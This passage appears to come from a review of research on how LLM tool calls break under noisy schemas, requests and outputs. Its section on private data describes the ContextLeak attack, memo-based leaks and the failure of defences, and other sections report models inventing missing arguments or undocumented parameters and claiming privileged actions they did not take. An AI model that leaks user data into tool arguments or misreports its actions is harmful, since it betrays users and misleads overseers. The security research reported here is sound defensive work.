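Ye and colleagues score function selection first, then split argument filling into two stages. Parameter identification requires exactly the right set of parameter names, and content filling requires the right value for each. With $t$ for the chosen tool, $P$ for the set of parameters, $c_i$ for the values and hats for the reference answers, the scores are

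$$s_{TS} = \mathbb{1}[t = \hat{t}\,], \qquad s_{PI} = s_{TS}\cdot\mathbb{1}[P = \hat{P}\,], \qquad s_{CF} = s_{PI}\prod_{i}\mathbb{1}[c_i = \hat{c}_i]$$

The table gives percentages for function selection, parameter identification and content filling, in that order. Each score is multiplied by the one before it, so a call with the wrong tool gets zero at all three stages. GPT-4 was the best of the six models at selecting tools in the Clean environment, and NexusRaven-13B-v1, an open model trained for tool use, was the worst. The human scores are averages for three university students.

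| Environment | GPT-4 | NexusRaven-13B-v1 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.0 / 52.4 / 40.0 | 55.2 / 15.2 / 1.9 | 88.6 / 88.6 / 74.3 |
| Slight | 77.1 / 44.3 / 35.7 | 52.9 / 17.1 / 3.3 | 88.6 / 85.7 / 74.3 |
| Medium | 84.3 / 53.8 / 46.2 | 53.3 / 14.8 / 1.9 | 88.6 / 82.9 / 71.4 |
| Heavy | 60.0 / 32.9 / 25.2 | 44.3 / 10.0 / 1.0 | 85.7 / 80.0 / 68.6 |
| Union | 58.1 / 39.0 / 30.5 | 42.9 / 11.4 / 1.9 | 85.7 / 82.9 / 71.4 |

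GPT-4's function selection score fell 22 points from Clean to Union, and the average across the six models fell 20. The students' score fell 3 points, so the altered schemas evidently still contained enough information to choose the right tool.

Almost all of GPT-4's loss in Union happened at the selection stage. When it chose the right tool, it identified the right parameters 65% of the time in Clean and 67% in Union. When it also identified the right parameters, it filled in the right values 76% of the time in Clean and 78% in Union. Nothing suggests that the noise in Union made GPT-4 much worse at filling arguments, although the cases where it chose the right tool may have been easier ones. In Heavy, however, the share with the right parameters fell to 55%, and the extra compulsory parameters may be part of the reason.

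NexusRaven-13B-v1's stable content-filling score isn't evidence of robustness, because the model completed only 2 of the 105 Clean calls and the score had almost no room to fall. GPT-4 scored higher in Medium than in Clean, but this is probably chance, since a single Clean case changes the score by nearly one percentage point.

### Models that correct the spelling

Surprisingly, both GPT models did worse with slightly misspelled names than with reversed or random ones. Ye and colleagues found from the models' outputs that they were correcting the misspellings, which produced names that didn't exist. For example, when the list contained a tool called `predOict_aTge`, GPT-3.5-turbo called `predict_age`.

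These corrections caused 34% of GPT-3.5-turbo's selection errors in Slight and 29% of GPT-4's, or about 29 and 14 cases out of 210. If the application had matched each corrected name to the nearest real one, GPT-3.5-turbo's score would have risen from 59% to about 73%, close to its Clean score of 75%, and GPT-4's from 77% to about 84%, above its Clean score of 80%. Nearly all of the damage at this level therefore came from copying the name wrongly.

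Smaller models also have trouble copying names. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in the five environments. Llama3.1-8B selected the right tool in 58.1% of Clean cases, 37.1% of Slight, 31.9% of Medium and 48.6% of Heavy. Unlike GPT-4, it did better with shuffled names than with meaningless ones. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because shuffled names still look like real tool names. Shuffled names may also be easier to copy.

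One way to test the copying explanation is to stop the model from writing any name that isn't on the list. When Lee and colleagues did this with the Clean names, Qwen2.5-7B's selection score rose from 49.5% to 78.1%, so more than half of its errors had been invalid outputs. Llama3.1-8B gained only 7 points. The restriction can also make a model call a tool when none fits. On a separate test of such cases, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%.

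### Tool names, parameter names and worked examples

Ye and colleagues also compared noise in tool names with noise in parameter names. Tool-name noise did more harm at every stage, and parameter noise hardly affected function selection. The scoring exaggerates the difference at the later stages, because choosing the wrong tool automatically counts as a failure there too. The comparison is also uneven because the Heavy setting shuffles every tool name but changes the parameters of only some tools. The selection result is more convincing because neither kind of noise automatically causes a failure at that stage.

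Worked examples in the prompt did not fix the problem. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first two turns of each interaction and scored the third. Its average content-filling score was 22.9 points higher than in the first turn, but the standard deviation across the five environments rose from 8.1 to 12.6 points. They concluded that examples improve accuracy without improving robustness. Some of the wider spread reflects the higher scores. The standard deviation was 23% of the average score in the first turn and about 21% in the third, so GPT-4 was roughly as sensitive to names as before.

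### Do real tools have names like these?

One objection is that developers choose their own tool names and rarely give a weather tool a meaningless name like `ABC`. Shuffled names are even less realistic. If the description of `delete_event` said that it created events, a cautious assistant might be right to ask before calling it.

But developers control only the names of their own tools. Lee and colleagues give examples of unclear names from MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools. `Figlet` converts text into ASCII fonts, `ad4mat` makes money from web traffic through tracking links, and `universal` opens web pages and analyses PDFs, among other things. Abbreviated and misleading names also occur in deployed software.

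Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools. Of 288 tools for sending email, 169 (59%) were called `send_email`, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. Their parameters varied far more, with 78 different sets of names, and the most common set covered only 15% of the 169 tools. A model that works with outside tools will therefore encounter unfamiliar but sensible names much more often than random strings.

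Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, took about 1,000 tasks from BFCL and another benchmark, Seal-Tools, and gave the right tool a new name that shared no content words with the old one. For example, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch`, and `book_flight` became `trip_reservation`. They left the descriptions unchanged. Wrong selections rose from 22.7% to 50.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.4% to 47.5% for Qwen-3.5-9B. They also rose from 4–9% to 20–31% for four recent strong models, so the problem is not limited to older models like those in RoTBench, which date from 2024 or earlier.

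Rewriting the description but keeping the name did much less harm, and the two smaller models selected the wrong tool 31.5% and 29.3% of the time. This is good evidence that these models rely more on names than on descriptions, although some of the new names, such as `lang_convert_amh` for an Amharic translator, are cryptic as well as unfamiliar.

These errors seem to come partly from models' existing preferences for particular tool names. Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and had six models answer each of 300 requests ten times. On average, the tool name a model gave most often accounted for 61–78% of its answers to a request. Errors were rare when the real tool had that name, but when it had another, they became more common the stronger the preference was. In one illustration, a model calls a tool by its old name after it has been renamed, much as GPT-3.5-turbo wrote `predict_age`.

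*When Names Disappear* (2025) reports similar evidence from programming. Hiding the names in code made models worse at predicting its output, although names have no effect on what the code does. When the code kept its original names, models sometimes gave a remembered output that was no longer correct. They almost stopped doing this when the names were hidden, which suggests that names help models retrieve memorised patterns.

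The effect of meaningless names also depends on the task. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced every function name with "func" and a number. Agents did only slightly worse on one of the three datasets but failed badly on the other two, even though they could try functions and see the results.

Parameter names can also affect selection when two tools do the same job. Li and colleagues offered five 2026 models a choice between two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. When one tool used `to` and the other used `recipient_id`, the models chose the `recipient_id` tool 1–10% of the time. When `receiver` replaced `recipient_id`, they chose that tool 35–51% of the time. The name `recipient_id` probably suggests an account number rather than an email address. The effect disappeared when both fields had the same description.

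This fits RoTBench's finding that parameter noise hardly affects selection. RoTBench has one right tool for each request, so an odd parameter name doesn't make any other tool suitable. When two tools are equivalent, a small doubt about one of them is enough to decide the choice. Li and colleagues found little effect from tool names, but their alternatives were all sensible names for tools that could do the job.

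### RoTTuning

Ye and colleagues' remedy, RoTTuning, trains a model on schemas with many kinds of noise. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes new requests, using the 105 benchmark requests as examples. After removing near-copies, the researchers had 4,077.
2. GPT-4 solves the new requests with clean tool names, in up to nine turns each. Every turn becomes a training example, which gives 12,247.
3. The researchers add noisy versions of some examples: 3,000 each for Slight, Medium and Heavy, and 1,500 for Union. The total is now 22,747.
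4. They fine-tune Llama-2-7B on the full set with LoRA.

The paper reports an average gain of 16.1 points, but the comparison model had neither the noisy examples nor LoRA. A fairer comparison is with a model trained with LoRA on the clean examples alone. The table shows percentages for training without the noisy examples, then with them.

| Environment | Function selection | Content filling |
|---|---|---|
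| Clean | 74.3 → 76.2 | 45.7 → 42.9 |
| Slight | 65.2 → 72.4 | 31.9 → 36.2 |
| Medium | 61.9 → 70.5 | 30.5 → 34.3 |
| Heavy | 50.5 → 65.2 | 10.5 → 28.1 |
| Union | 40.0 → 63.8 | 12.4 → 28.6 |

The average gain is 11.2 points for function selection and 7.8 for content filling. The trained model also produced only 3 nonexistent tool names across all the environments, compared with 23 for GPT-4. It did slightly worse on clean schemas, where parameter identification fell from 61.0% to 55.2% and content filling fell by about three cases out of 105. The training set is nearly twice as large, so training takes longer, and the extra examples may account for some of the gain.

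The test also favoured RoTTuning because its training requests were modelled on the test requests and the noise followed the same rules. Qi and colleagues later applied RoTTuning to newer models and tested it on changes not covered in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced wrong selections after renaming from 50.4% to 35.3%. But errors rose from 31.5% to 35.2% with reworded descriptions and from 38.0% to 43.1% with added distractor tools. Training on strange names apparently didn't improve the model's use of schemas in general.

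### Function masking

Lin and colleagues took a more drastic approach with Hammer, a family of small function-calling models. During training they hide the names altogether, so that the model has to use the descriptions. For each masked example, they replace the function name and every parameter name with random strings. They also randomise the default values and add them to the parameter descriptions. Finally, they put the same random strings into the correct answer. A masked version of the calendar tool might look like this:

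```json
{
  "name": "qT7vLw",
  "description": "Moves an existing event to a new date and time.",
  "parameters": {
    "x9f": {"type": "string", "description": "Event to move"},
    "b2k": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"},
    "mz4": {"type": "string", "description": "24-hour HH:MM"}
  }
}
```

The answer to learn is now `qT7vLw(x9f="Budget review", b2k="2026-06-12", mz4="15:00")`. Because the strings are random, memorising them is no use on other examples.

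Hammer's training data came from a public set of 60,000 function-calling examples. Lin and colleagues added 7,500 examples from which they had removed the right function, so the correct response was to call nothing. When they masked the names in a test set, Hammer's accuracy fell much less than that of xLAM-1B-fc, which was trained on the same public data without masking.

Lin and colleagues measured the benefit on ordinary names using five test sets from four other benchmarks, scored by F1, which penalises both wrong and missing items. Hammer-7B averaged 76.2 for complete calls and xLAM-7B-fc averaged 67.7, but the two started from different base models. Lin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, from the same family as xLAM's base, which averaged 74.9. It gained 7.3 points over xLAM for complete calls and 12.8 for function names alone. The 1.3-billion-parameter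 version gained 4.1 and 3.2 points on the same two measures. Some of these gains may come from the 7,500 extra examples rather than the masking. The gains were also uneven, and the larger DeepSeek model did worse than xLAM on both API-Bank test sets.

Masking slows learning when the test tools resemble the training tools. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen2 model on Seal-Tools with different shares of masked examples. Heavy masking slowed its progress on Seal-Tools but improved its results on API-Bank. A developer whose tools never change may therefore do better without masking, which is more useful for an assistant that loads new tools from outside servers. As the share of extra no-call examples grew, the model got better at declining to call a tool but worse at writing calls. A share of about 10% gave the best balance.

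Masking also depends on good descriptions. In Li and colleagues' data, 65% of the `send_email` tools had only a brief description. A model that relies more on descriptions could be easier to mislead with a false one, though Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

A later paper, *ToolPRM* (2025), describes a model that guides another model as it writes a call, and uses masking on only part of the training data. Masking raised the average BFCL score from 84.9% to 85.6%, a small gain on a benchmark where most names are already clear.

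### Remedies without retraining

Lee and colleagues instead change the names to suit the model. Their method, PA-Tool, gives the model a tool's description and has it suggest 32 names. Two suggestions count as similar if the number of single-character edits between them is at most a fifth of the length of the longest suggestion. PA-Tool picks the suggestion that is similar to the most others, on the theory that a model repeats the names it saw most often in training. For example, it renamed `Figlet` to `ascii_converter`. The application then needs a lookup table to turn the new names back into the real ones.

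Replacing RoTBench's Clean names with PA-Tool's raised function selection by 6 to 10 points in the four small models, with Llama3.1-8B going from 58.1% to 68.6%. Names that a person would find clear were apparently not the best for these models. Argument filling improved less, and Llama3.3-70B lost a point in selection. Renaming all 568 tools took at most 16 seconds. Some new names were worse, such as `cart_qr_generator` for `ShoppingAssistant`. However, three people with software experience preferred the new name in about half of their judgements and the old one in about a tenth.

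EscapeGuard, a method from Qi and colleagues, intervenes while the model is running and leaves the tool names unchanged. It uses a small classifier on the model's internal activations to detect when the tool list conflicts with the model's habits. If the classifier's score is above 0.6, EscapeGuard increases the model's attention to the names and descriptions in the list, and then to the chosen tool's parameters. Wrong selections after renaming fell from 50.4% to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, and responses took 4–6% longer. With distractor tools, errors fell only from 38.0% to 24.3%, probably because the extra attention goes to the distractors as well. The method needs access to the model's internals, so developers cannot use it on a closed model they reach through an API.

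## How argument names and values go wrong

A model that chooses the right function can still leave out an argument, invent a parameter or fill in the wrong value. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted these mistakes into five types and tested which changes to a model's input cause them. Deleting a detail from the user's request did the most damage. However, no model can reliably fill in a detail it never received, so this result reflects guessing more than sensitivity to wording.

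### Five types of failure

The researchers based the five types on calls written by ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools. Three annotators revised the categories until they almost always agreed. The examples in this table are from the paper.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The model leaves out an argument that the task needs | Asked to guess the gender of "Alex from the United States", it sends the name but not the country |
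| Redundant information | It sets a real parameter that the user never mentioned | Asked for jobs in the tech industry, it limits the search to the US |
| Hallucinated name | It uses a parameter that the tool doesn't have | Asked for page 5 of a message board, it writes `page_size="5"` |
| Task deviation | The value doesn't fit the request | Asked about Australia, it writes `region="US"` |
| Specification mismatch | The value has the wrong type, range or format | It writes `region="Australia"` where the tool expects `AU` |

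The types overlap, and Xiong and colleagues found more than one in over half of the failed runs. In one of the paper's examples of task deviation, a user wants the first three articles on dark matter and the model writes `id_list="0,1,2,3"`. The model misinterpreted the request, but the tool also rejected the value's format, so the error is also a specification mismatch. Task deviation often accompanied the other types, especially redundant information, but not hallucinated names.

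### Fifteen changes to the input

For each of four models, Xiong and colleagues collected 600 tasks that the model had handled correctly and used its original calls as the reference. The tasks came from ToolBench, a public set of tool-use requests, plus some that GPT-4 wrote. The researchers then reran each task once with each of 15 changes to the tool schemas, the user's request or the results that tools returned, for a total of 9,000 runs per model. A run fails if its arguments differ from the reference in any of the five ways.

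The table shows the failure rates for GPT-3.5-Turbo in percent. One run can count under several types.

| Text changed | Change | Task deviation | Specification mismatch | Hallucinated name | Missing information | Redundant information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Descriptions of required parameters removed | 19.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| Schema | Usage examples removed | 20.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
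| Schema | Descriptions taken from unrelated tools | 27.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| Schema | Descriptions of two parameters swapped | 21.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Schema | Parameter descriptions reordered | 20.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Schema | Wrong data types | 46.0 | 23.2 | 0.3 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Request | First detail removed | 58.2 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Request | Last detail removed | 58.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
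| Request | Details replaced with complicated descriptions | 27.3 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Request | Similar but irrelevant details added | 20.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Result | Key names replaced with "Object" and a number | 18.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Result | "ID_" added in front of IDs | 20.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| Result | Key names in camel case (`eventTitle`) | 19.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
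| Result | Key names with underscores (`event_title`) | 18.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Result | Broken JSON | 19.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 3.8 |

Wrong data types are fourth among the schema changes in the paper's text but sixth in its results table. A reader who matches the two lists by position would wrongly attribute the 46% to reordering.

Wrong data types in the schema caused specification mismatches in 20.5–24% of runs across the four models, while no other change caused them in more than 8%. These failures are partly built into the test, because when the schema falsely lists a number as a string, a model that writes a string is following the schema.

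After descriptions were removed, ToolLLaMA-v2 left out needed information in 22% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 15%, both far more than after any other change. GPT-3.5-Turbo more often added arguments that nobody had asked for.

Broken JSON in the results hardly affected the arguments but greatly reduced task accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's task accuracy was 56% with broken results and about 85% with the other changes to results. A score based only on arguments would not have shown this difference.

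### How much of this is noise?

GPT-3.5-Turbo's task deviation rate was about 19% even when only the style of the key names in tool results changed. Writing `eventTitle` instead of `event_title` seems unlikely to make a model search for the wrong country. Xiong and colleagues don't report a rerun with no changes, so we can't tell from their table how often the model would have departed from its earlier calls anyway.

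Most of the 19% is probably ordinary variation between runs. Ten of the 15 changes produced rates between 18% and 22%, although they have little in common. Short keys such as `id` and `title` are the same in both styles, so restyling must often have changed very little. A tool's result also can't affect the first call, because the model writes that call before the tool returns anything.

Some of the deviations may also be harmless variants, like "Miami, FL". After changes to tool results, 14–18% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's wrong values scored above 0.8 for word overlap with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

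Dong and colleagues tested whether a user's income affected the calls made by two DeepSeek models. They sent the models the same input five times in each of several conditions. All 120 pairs of repeated calls differed, mostly in free-text wording and a status field. Without the repeats, they could have mistaken these differences for an effect of income.

The next table compares the four models. The first three columns of figures show task deviation, and the last shows the range of hallucinated names across all 15 changes. All values are percentages.

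| Model | Keys restyled (camel case / underscores) | Detail removed (first / last) | Wrong data types | Hallucinated names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.0 / 18.8 | 58.2 / 58.8 | 46.0 | 0.3–1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.2 / 19.3 | 51.3 / 50.5 | 49.0 | 0–0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 6.8 / 9.0 | 41.7 / 44.3 | 14.2 | 1.2–3.7 |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 55.2 / 55.2 | 37.8 | 0–0.3 |

ToolLLaMA-v2 deviated in under 1% of runs with restyled keys, so restyling has almost no effect on that model, and its calls evidently vary little between runs. The GPT models may vary more between runs, or they may be more sensitive to key names. Only a rerun with unchanged input would rule out greater sensitivity.

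With 600 runs, chance can move a rate near 19% by about three points either way. If 19% is the noise level for GPT-3.5-Turbo, removing a detail adds about 39 points to task deviation, wrong data types add 27, and unrelated descriptions and complicated phrasing each add 8 or 9. The other ten changes have no clear effect.

### When a detail is missing

Removing a detail from a prompt can change the right answer, so it is not a meaning-preserving perturbation. Suppose the calendar user types "Move my budget review to Friday 12 June" and leaves out "at 3 pm". The reference call still contains "15:00", but a careful assistant would ask for a time, or perhaps keep the event's current one. The test has only one turn, so no user can answer a question. Xiong and colleagues found that the models tended to make up a value and continue.

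Made-up values rarely caused an error that would alert anyone. ToolLLaMA-v2's output differed from the reference in 55% of the runs with a missing detail, yet about 96% of its calls ran successfully and its task accuracy was about 94%.

The models did better when they could recover the missing detail. For example, if a request for "Japanese language (ja)" omits the code "ja", the language is still clear. Xiong and colleagues found that in other cases the model called another tool to look up what was missing.

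The 58% therefore mainly measures guessing. Guessing is still a serious weakness, because real users often leave out details. In *HammerBench*, a benchmark for phone assistants, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that 76% of requests in real users' logs had fewer than ten tokens.

One benchmark includes incomplete requests and scores the function and parameter names in the model's call. GPT-4o was right on 79% of both complete and incomplete requests. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 73% on complete requests to 51% on incomplete ones, and Ministral-8B fell from 78% to 32%. The two sets contain different requests, but the results suggest that a strong model can distinguish the details a request provides from those it omits.

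Even for GPT-4o, the share of turns completed before the first mistake fell from 68.5% to 56.5% when a user changed a value after the tool had run. The model was right on only 56% of requests that referred indirectly to outside information, such as a time in a Facebook message, instead of stating it.

### Asking instead of guessing

*Learning to Ask* (2024) introduced a set of unclear requests called NoisyToolBench and a method that lets a model ask for clarification when it is uncertain. The method improved results significantly, but they remained far from perfect. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that agents tended to make up missing arguments on NoisyToolBench instead of asking for them.

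Wang and colleagues suggest using ordinary code to find missing parameters. The model drafts a call at every turn with whatever details it has, the code compares the draft with the schema, and the assistant asks about any parameters that are missing. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this and trained a second copy to decide for itself when to ask. In 100 test conversations judged by people, the first version succeeded 84% of the time and the second 68%. But the code can only find parameters that the model left empty, so it misses any value the model has made up, such as "15:00".

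Newer methods try to estimate how uncertain the request is. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model scores each request from 0 to 1 before acting. A score of 0.5 means the request leaves open a choice about which the user probably has a preference. Scoring could catch the made-up "15:00" if the model detects that it is guessing.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask the user a question only when the answer should narrow down what the user wants. In its main example, the agent asks after a tool call has failed. An agent that waits for a failure would miss a call that succeeds with the wrong value, such as one that moves a meeting to the wrong time.

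An assistant can also ask too many questions. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes an agent that asks a customer for a ticket number it could have looked up. The paper separates uncertainty about the user's goal, which only the user can resolve, from uncertainty about facts that the agent can check with its tools. The calendar assistant should ask for the new time but look up the title of the event. *AgentAbstain* tests for excessive caution by pairing unclear requests with similar requests that the agent should carry out.

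### Where hallucinated names come from

Hallucinated names were rare in all 15 tests, and their frequency hardly changed with the input. Xiong and colleagues concluded that these errors come mainly from the model itself and recommended fine-tuning rather than improving the input. But none of their 15 changes renames a parameter, and an unexpected parameter name is the most obvious way for the input to cause this error.

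Qi and colleagues renamed parameters and counted argument errors only in calls where the model had selected the right tool. In 24–28% of these calls, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B either invented a parameter name or gave a bad value.

They also measured which argument names models use out of habit, by giving them a tool's name without its schema. As with tool names, the stronger the habit, the more often a model invented an argument name when the schema used a different one, with correlations of 0.50–0.64. The correlations were weaker for wrong values, at 0.30–0.38. Llama-3.1-8B invented argument names in 8.4% of calls for the fifth of inputs where EscapeGuard's classifier detected the least conflict, and in 35.6% for the fifth where it detected the most.

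Xiong and colleagues are partly right, because the habit comes from the model but the schema determines whether it does any harm. Fine-tuning is not an obvious fix either. Qi and colleagues tested five existing methods for reducing bad tool calls, three of which retrain the model, and none changed the rate of argument errors by more than 1.5 points. All five were tuned on the original names. EscapeGuard reduced invented argument names by up to 67%.

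Some wrong argument names come directly from the input. In *TAPS* (2025), a study of personalised assistants, models called a travel tool with `city`, a parameter of a restaurant tool, instead of `location`. One Mistral model confused similar names in this way in half of the 100 examples that the researchers checked.

Incomplete requests may also contribute to these errors. Wang and colleagues compared the first turn of a conversation, when details were still missing, with the last. Between the two, the rate of incorrect parameter names fell from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.5% to 6.6% for GPT-4o. However, this measure may include real parameters that the model filled in too early, which the five-type scheme would classify as redundant information.

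Better names help models select functions more than they help them fill in arguments. PA-Tool, the renaming method from Lee and colleagues, reduced made-up tool names by 80% but raised parameter identification scores by at most 4.3 points, perhaps because a clearer name doesn't necessarily stop a model from omitting a parameter.

### Undocumented parameters

An invented parameter usually makes a call fail, but some servers accept parameters that their schemas don't list. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues tested whether 16 models would guess them, using six tools, five of which had risky hidden parameters. In one case, a messaging tool's schema lists only the recipient and the text, but the server also accepts `bcc`. The user asks the model to send someone a copy of the chat without the other person knowing.

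Only 6 of the 768 trials (0.78%) produced a call with a risky hidden parameter, and all six came from three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. This rate counts only guesses that match a risky parameter on the server. Plausible guesses that match no parameter on the server are counted in another category, so the low rate doesn't show that models rarely invent parameters.

The standard system prompt encouraged guessing by telling models to try their best with the tool even if the schema lacked the necessary capability. A stricter prompt that banned undocumented parameters lowered their rate from 0.93% to 0.60%, but with six cases in total, the difference is about two calls. Rejecting every argument name that isn't in the schema would be more reliable.

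Such a check doesn't affect what the model tells the user. In 66% of trials, the text accompanying the call claimed or implied privileged behaviour. A keyword filter and GPT-4o-mini classified the text. One model, for example, wrote that code would run outside its protected environment, although nothing in the call would make that happen. Some of these claims may just repeat the user's request, since the user had often asked for the privilege outright.

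### Private data in arguments

Whatever a model writes in an argument goes to whoever runs the tool, so an attacker can use arguments to collect private information. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, studied a malicious tool that a user installed by mistake. Such a tool normally receives only its arguments, not the rest of the conversation, so the attack works only if the model selects the tool and copies private context into the call.

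The tool's name and description are written to make the agent select the tool and fill its arguments with private information from the agent's context. They present the tool as a normal part of the agent's workflow and the private information as something the tool needs to work correctly, without openly telling the model to leak anything. Jia and colleagues trained a language model to write such descriptions, rewarding it when a test agent selected the tool and when the arguments closely matched the agent's context.

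The table shows how often agents selected the tool and how closely the arguments matched the private text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity scores cover only the trials where the agent selected the tool. The attackers trained against Qwen3-8B and had no access to the other models during training.

| Agent's model | User's prompt: selected | Similarity | Conversation history: selected | Similarity |
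|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 0.99 | 89% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 0.98 | 65% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 0.91 | 65% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 0.95 | 67% | 0.91 |

Many ordinary tools need the user's request as an argument, which makes the results for the user's prompt less surprising. A simple injection attack that succeeded at getting selected in only 14% of trials still reached a similarity of 0.84 for the prompt. For the conversation history, it reached 0.57, compared with 0.85 for ContextLeak.

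Getting an attacker's tool selected doesn't ensure that its arguments will reveal the targeted information. When the target was the list of installed tools, the agent selected a tool from ToolHijacker, an attack designed to get its tool selected, in 69% of trials, but the arguments then revealed only 29% of the tool names on average. The agent selected ContextLeak's tool in 86% of trials, and the arguments revealed 65% of the names.

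Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, selected the malicious tool in 22 of 100 test cases, with a similarity of 0.77. It chose from 20 tools, whereas the attackers had trained with three to five legitimate ones, so the longer list may partly explain the lower rate.

Jia and colleagues also tested defences that train a model to resist instructions in untrusted text. In the prompt trials, Llama-3-8B-Instruct selected the malicious tool 43% of the time with no defence, 8% with StruQ and 10% with SecAlign, but 42% with the newer Meta-SecAlign. They argue that StruQ and SecAlign work mainly by making the model worse at calling tools, but their figures support this only partly. With no attack, the share of correct tool selections fell from 18% to 15% with StruQ and 17% with SecAlign, and the quality of arguments fell from 3.55 out of 10 to 2.83 and 2.57. These losses are much smaller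 than the drop in the attack's success. However, the model is a poor test of any defence because it chose the right tool only 18% of the time even with no defence or attack.

Four detectors that scan tool descriptions for malicious text did worse, missing at least 97% of 200 malicious descriptions. The detectors look for explicit instructions or suspicious wording, and these descriptions contain little of either.

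An attacker may not need to publish a tool. In an experiment by Dong and colleagues, the tool is legitimate and the attacker controls only a memo that presents personal details as mandatory. Across 120 sessions, the share that leaked details ranged from 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's figure makes it look safer than it was, because only 14 of its 24 responses contained arguments that the software could read, and five of those 14 leaked. Leaking sessions revealed an average of 3.25 of the four protected details: age, gender, income and occupation.

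Stricter privacy instructions helped some models much more than others. Overall, the models leaked in 67% of sessions with no visible privacy rule and in 27% with the strictest rule, which stated that it took priority over any memo. Under that rule, neither DeepSeek model leaked anything, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 4 of 6 sessions with no rule and in 4 of 6 with the strictest one. Reading a model's reply wouldn't reliably reveal a leak, since the DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without once mentioning an exception to the policy.

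Dong and colleagues therefore propose checking the arguments before the tool runs. Their monitor records where each private value came from and which purposes, tools and fields it is approved for, and it blocks any call that breaks those rules. In a replay of 12 sessions, it blocked all 12 calls that copied the profile. In a second replay, it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed three permitted ones. The researchers have not yet tested it on a running agent, and it recognises only exact values and conversions registered in advance, so a paraphrase could get through. Rules against an attack like ContextLeak would also be harder to write, because most tools legitimately need some of what the user typed.

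## Finding the first stage at which a call fails

A wrong argument can result from an earlier mistake. If the calendar assistant wrongly chooses `create_event`, it fills in `date` instead of `new_date`. A developer who notices only the missing `new_date` may then work on argument filling when the problem is function selection. Zheng, Wu and Chang built *ToolRobustBench* to distinguish selection errors from argument errors. In their tests of seven models, most failures caused by changes to schemas and requests came from choosing the wrong tool. Damaged tool outputs lowered success much more, but they reach the model only after it has made its call.

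### Forty-two versions of each task

The benchmark has 40 tools, all small local programs that always return the same result for the same arguments. The main experiment uses 16 of them, with three seed tasks for each. In one of these 48 tasks, a user wants to get from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks for the way to go, "not just the time". The right call is `calculate_route(origin="hotel", target="expo", profile="metro")`, which returns a trip of 9 km and 22 minutes. A similar tool, `estimate_travel_time`, takes the same three arguments.

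Zheng and colleagues changed each task in 14 ways, which fall into four groups:

- **Tool interface:** less readable tool names, vaguer descriptions, or similar tools that look even more alike.
- **User's request:** indirect wording, vague details, distracting context, or contradictions.
- **Tool output:** rearranged fields, missing evidence, wrong values, or competing answers.
- **Runtime:** unavailable services, conflicting results from repeated attempts, or unclear error messages.

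Each change comes in three strengths. For example, a light name change uses a readable alias, and stronger ones use names that look like internal codes. Applying 14 changes at three strengths to 48 tasks gave 2,016 altered tasks per model. Each model was also tested on the 48 unaltered tasks once for each group, so the seven models produced 15,456 records.

A run succeeds only if the tool, the arguments and the final result are all correct. In the output tests, the model makes its call, receives a damaged result and must still give the answer the undamaged result contained. In the runtime tests, the model must also determine whether the call failed, why, and whether to retry it. This table shows average success across the seven models, with the figures for each strength calculated from the individual models' scores.

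| What changed | Unaltered | Light | Medium | Heavy | Mean of the three strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.841 | 0.918 |
| User's request | 0.988 | 0.958 | 0.866 | 0.494 | 0.773 |
| Runtime | 0.979 | 0.954 | 0.603 | 0.506 | 0.688 |
| Tool output | 0.955 | 0.620 | 0.528 | 0.216 | 0.455 |

Success on unaltered tasks averaged 0.979. Light interface changes had no measurable effect, and light request changes lowered success by about three points. Most of the drop from altered requests came from heavy changes; half of the runs with heavy changes failed.

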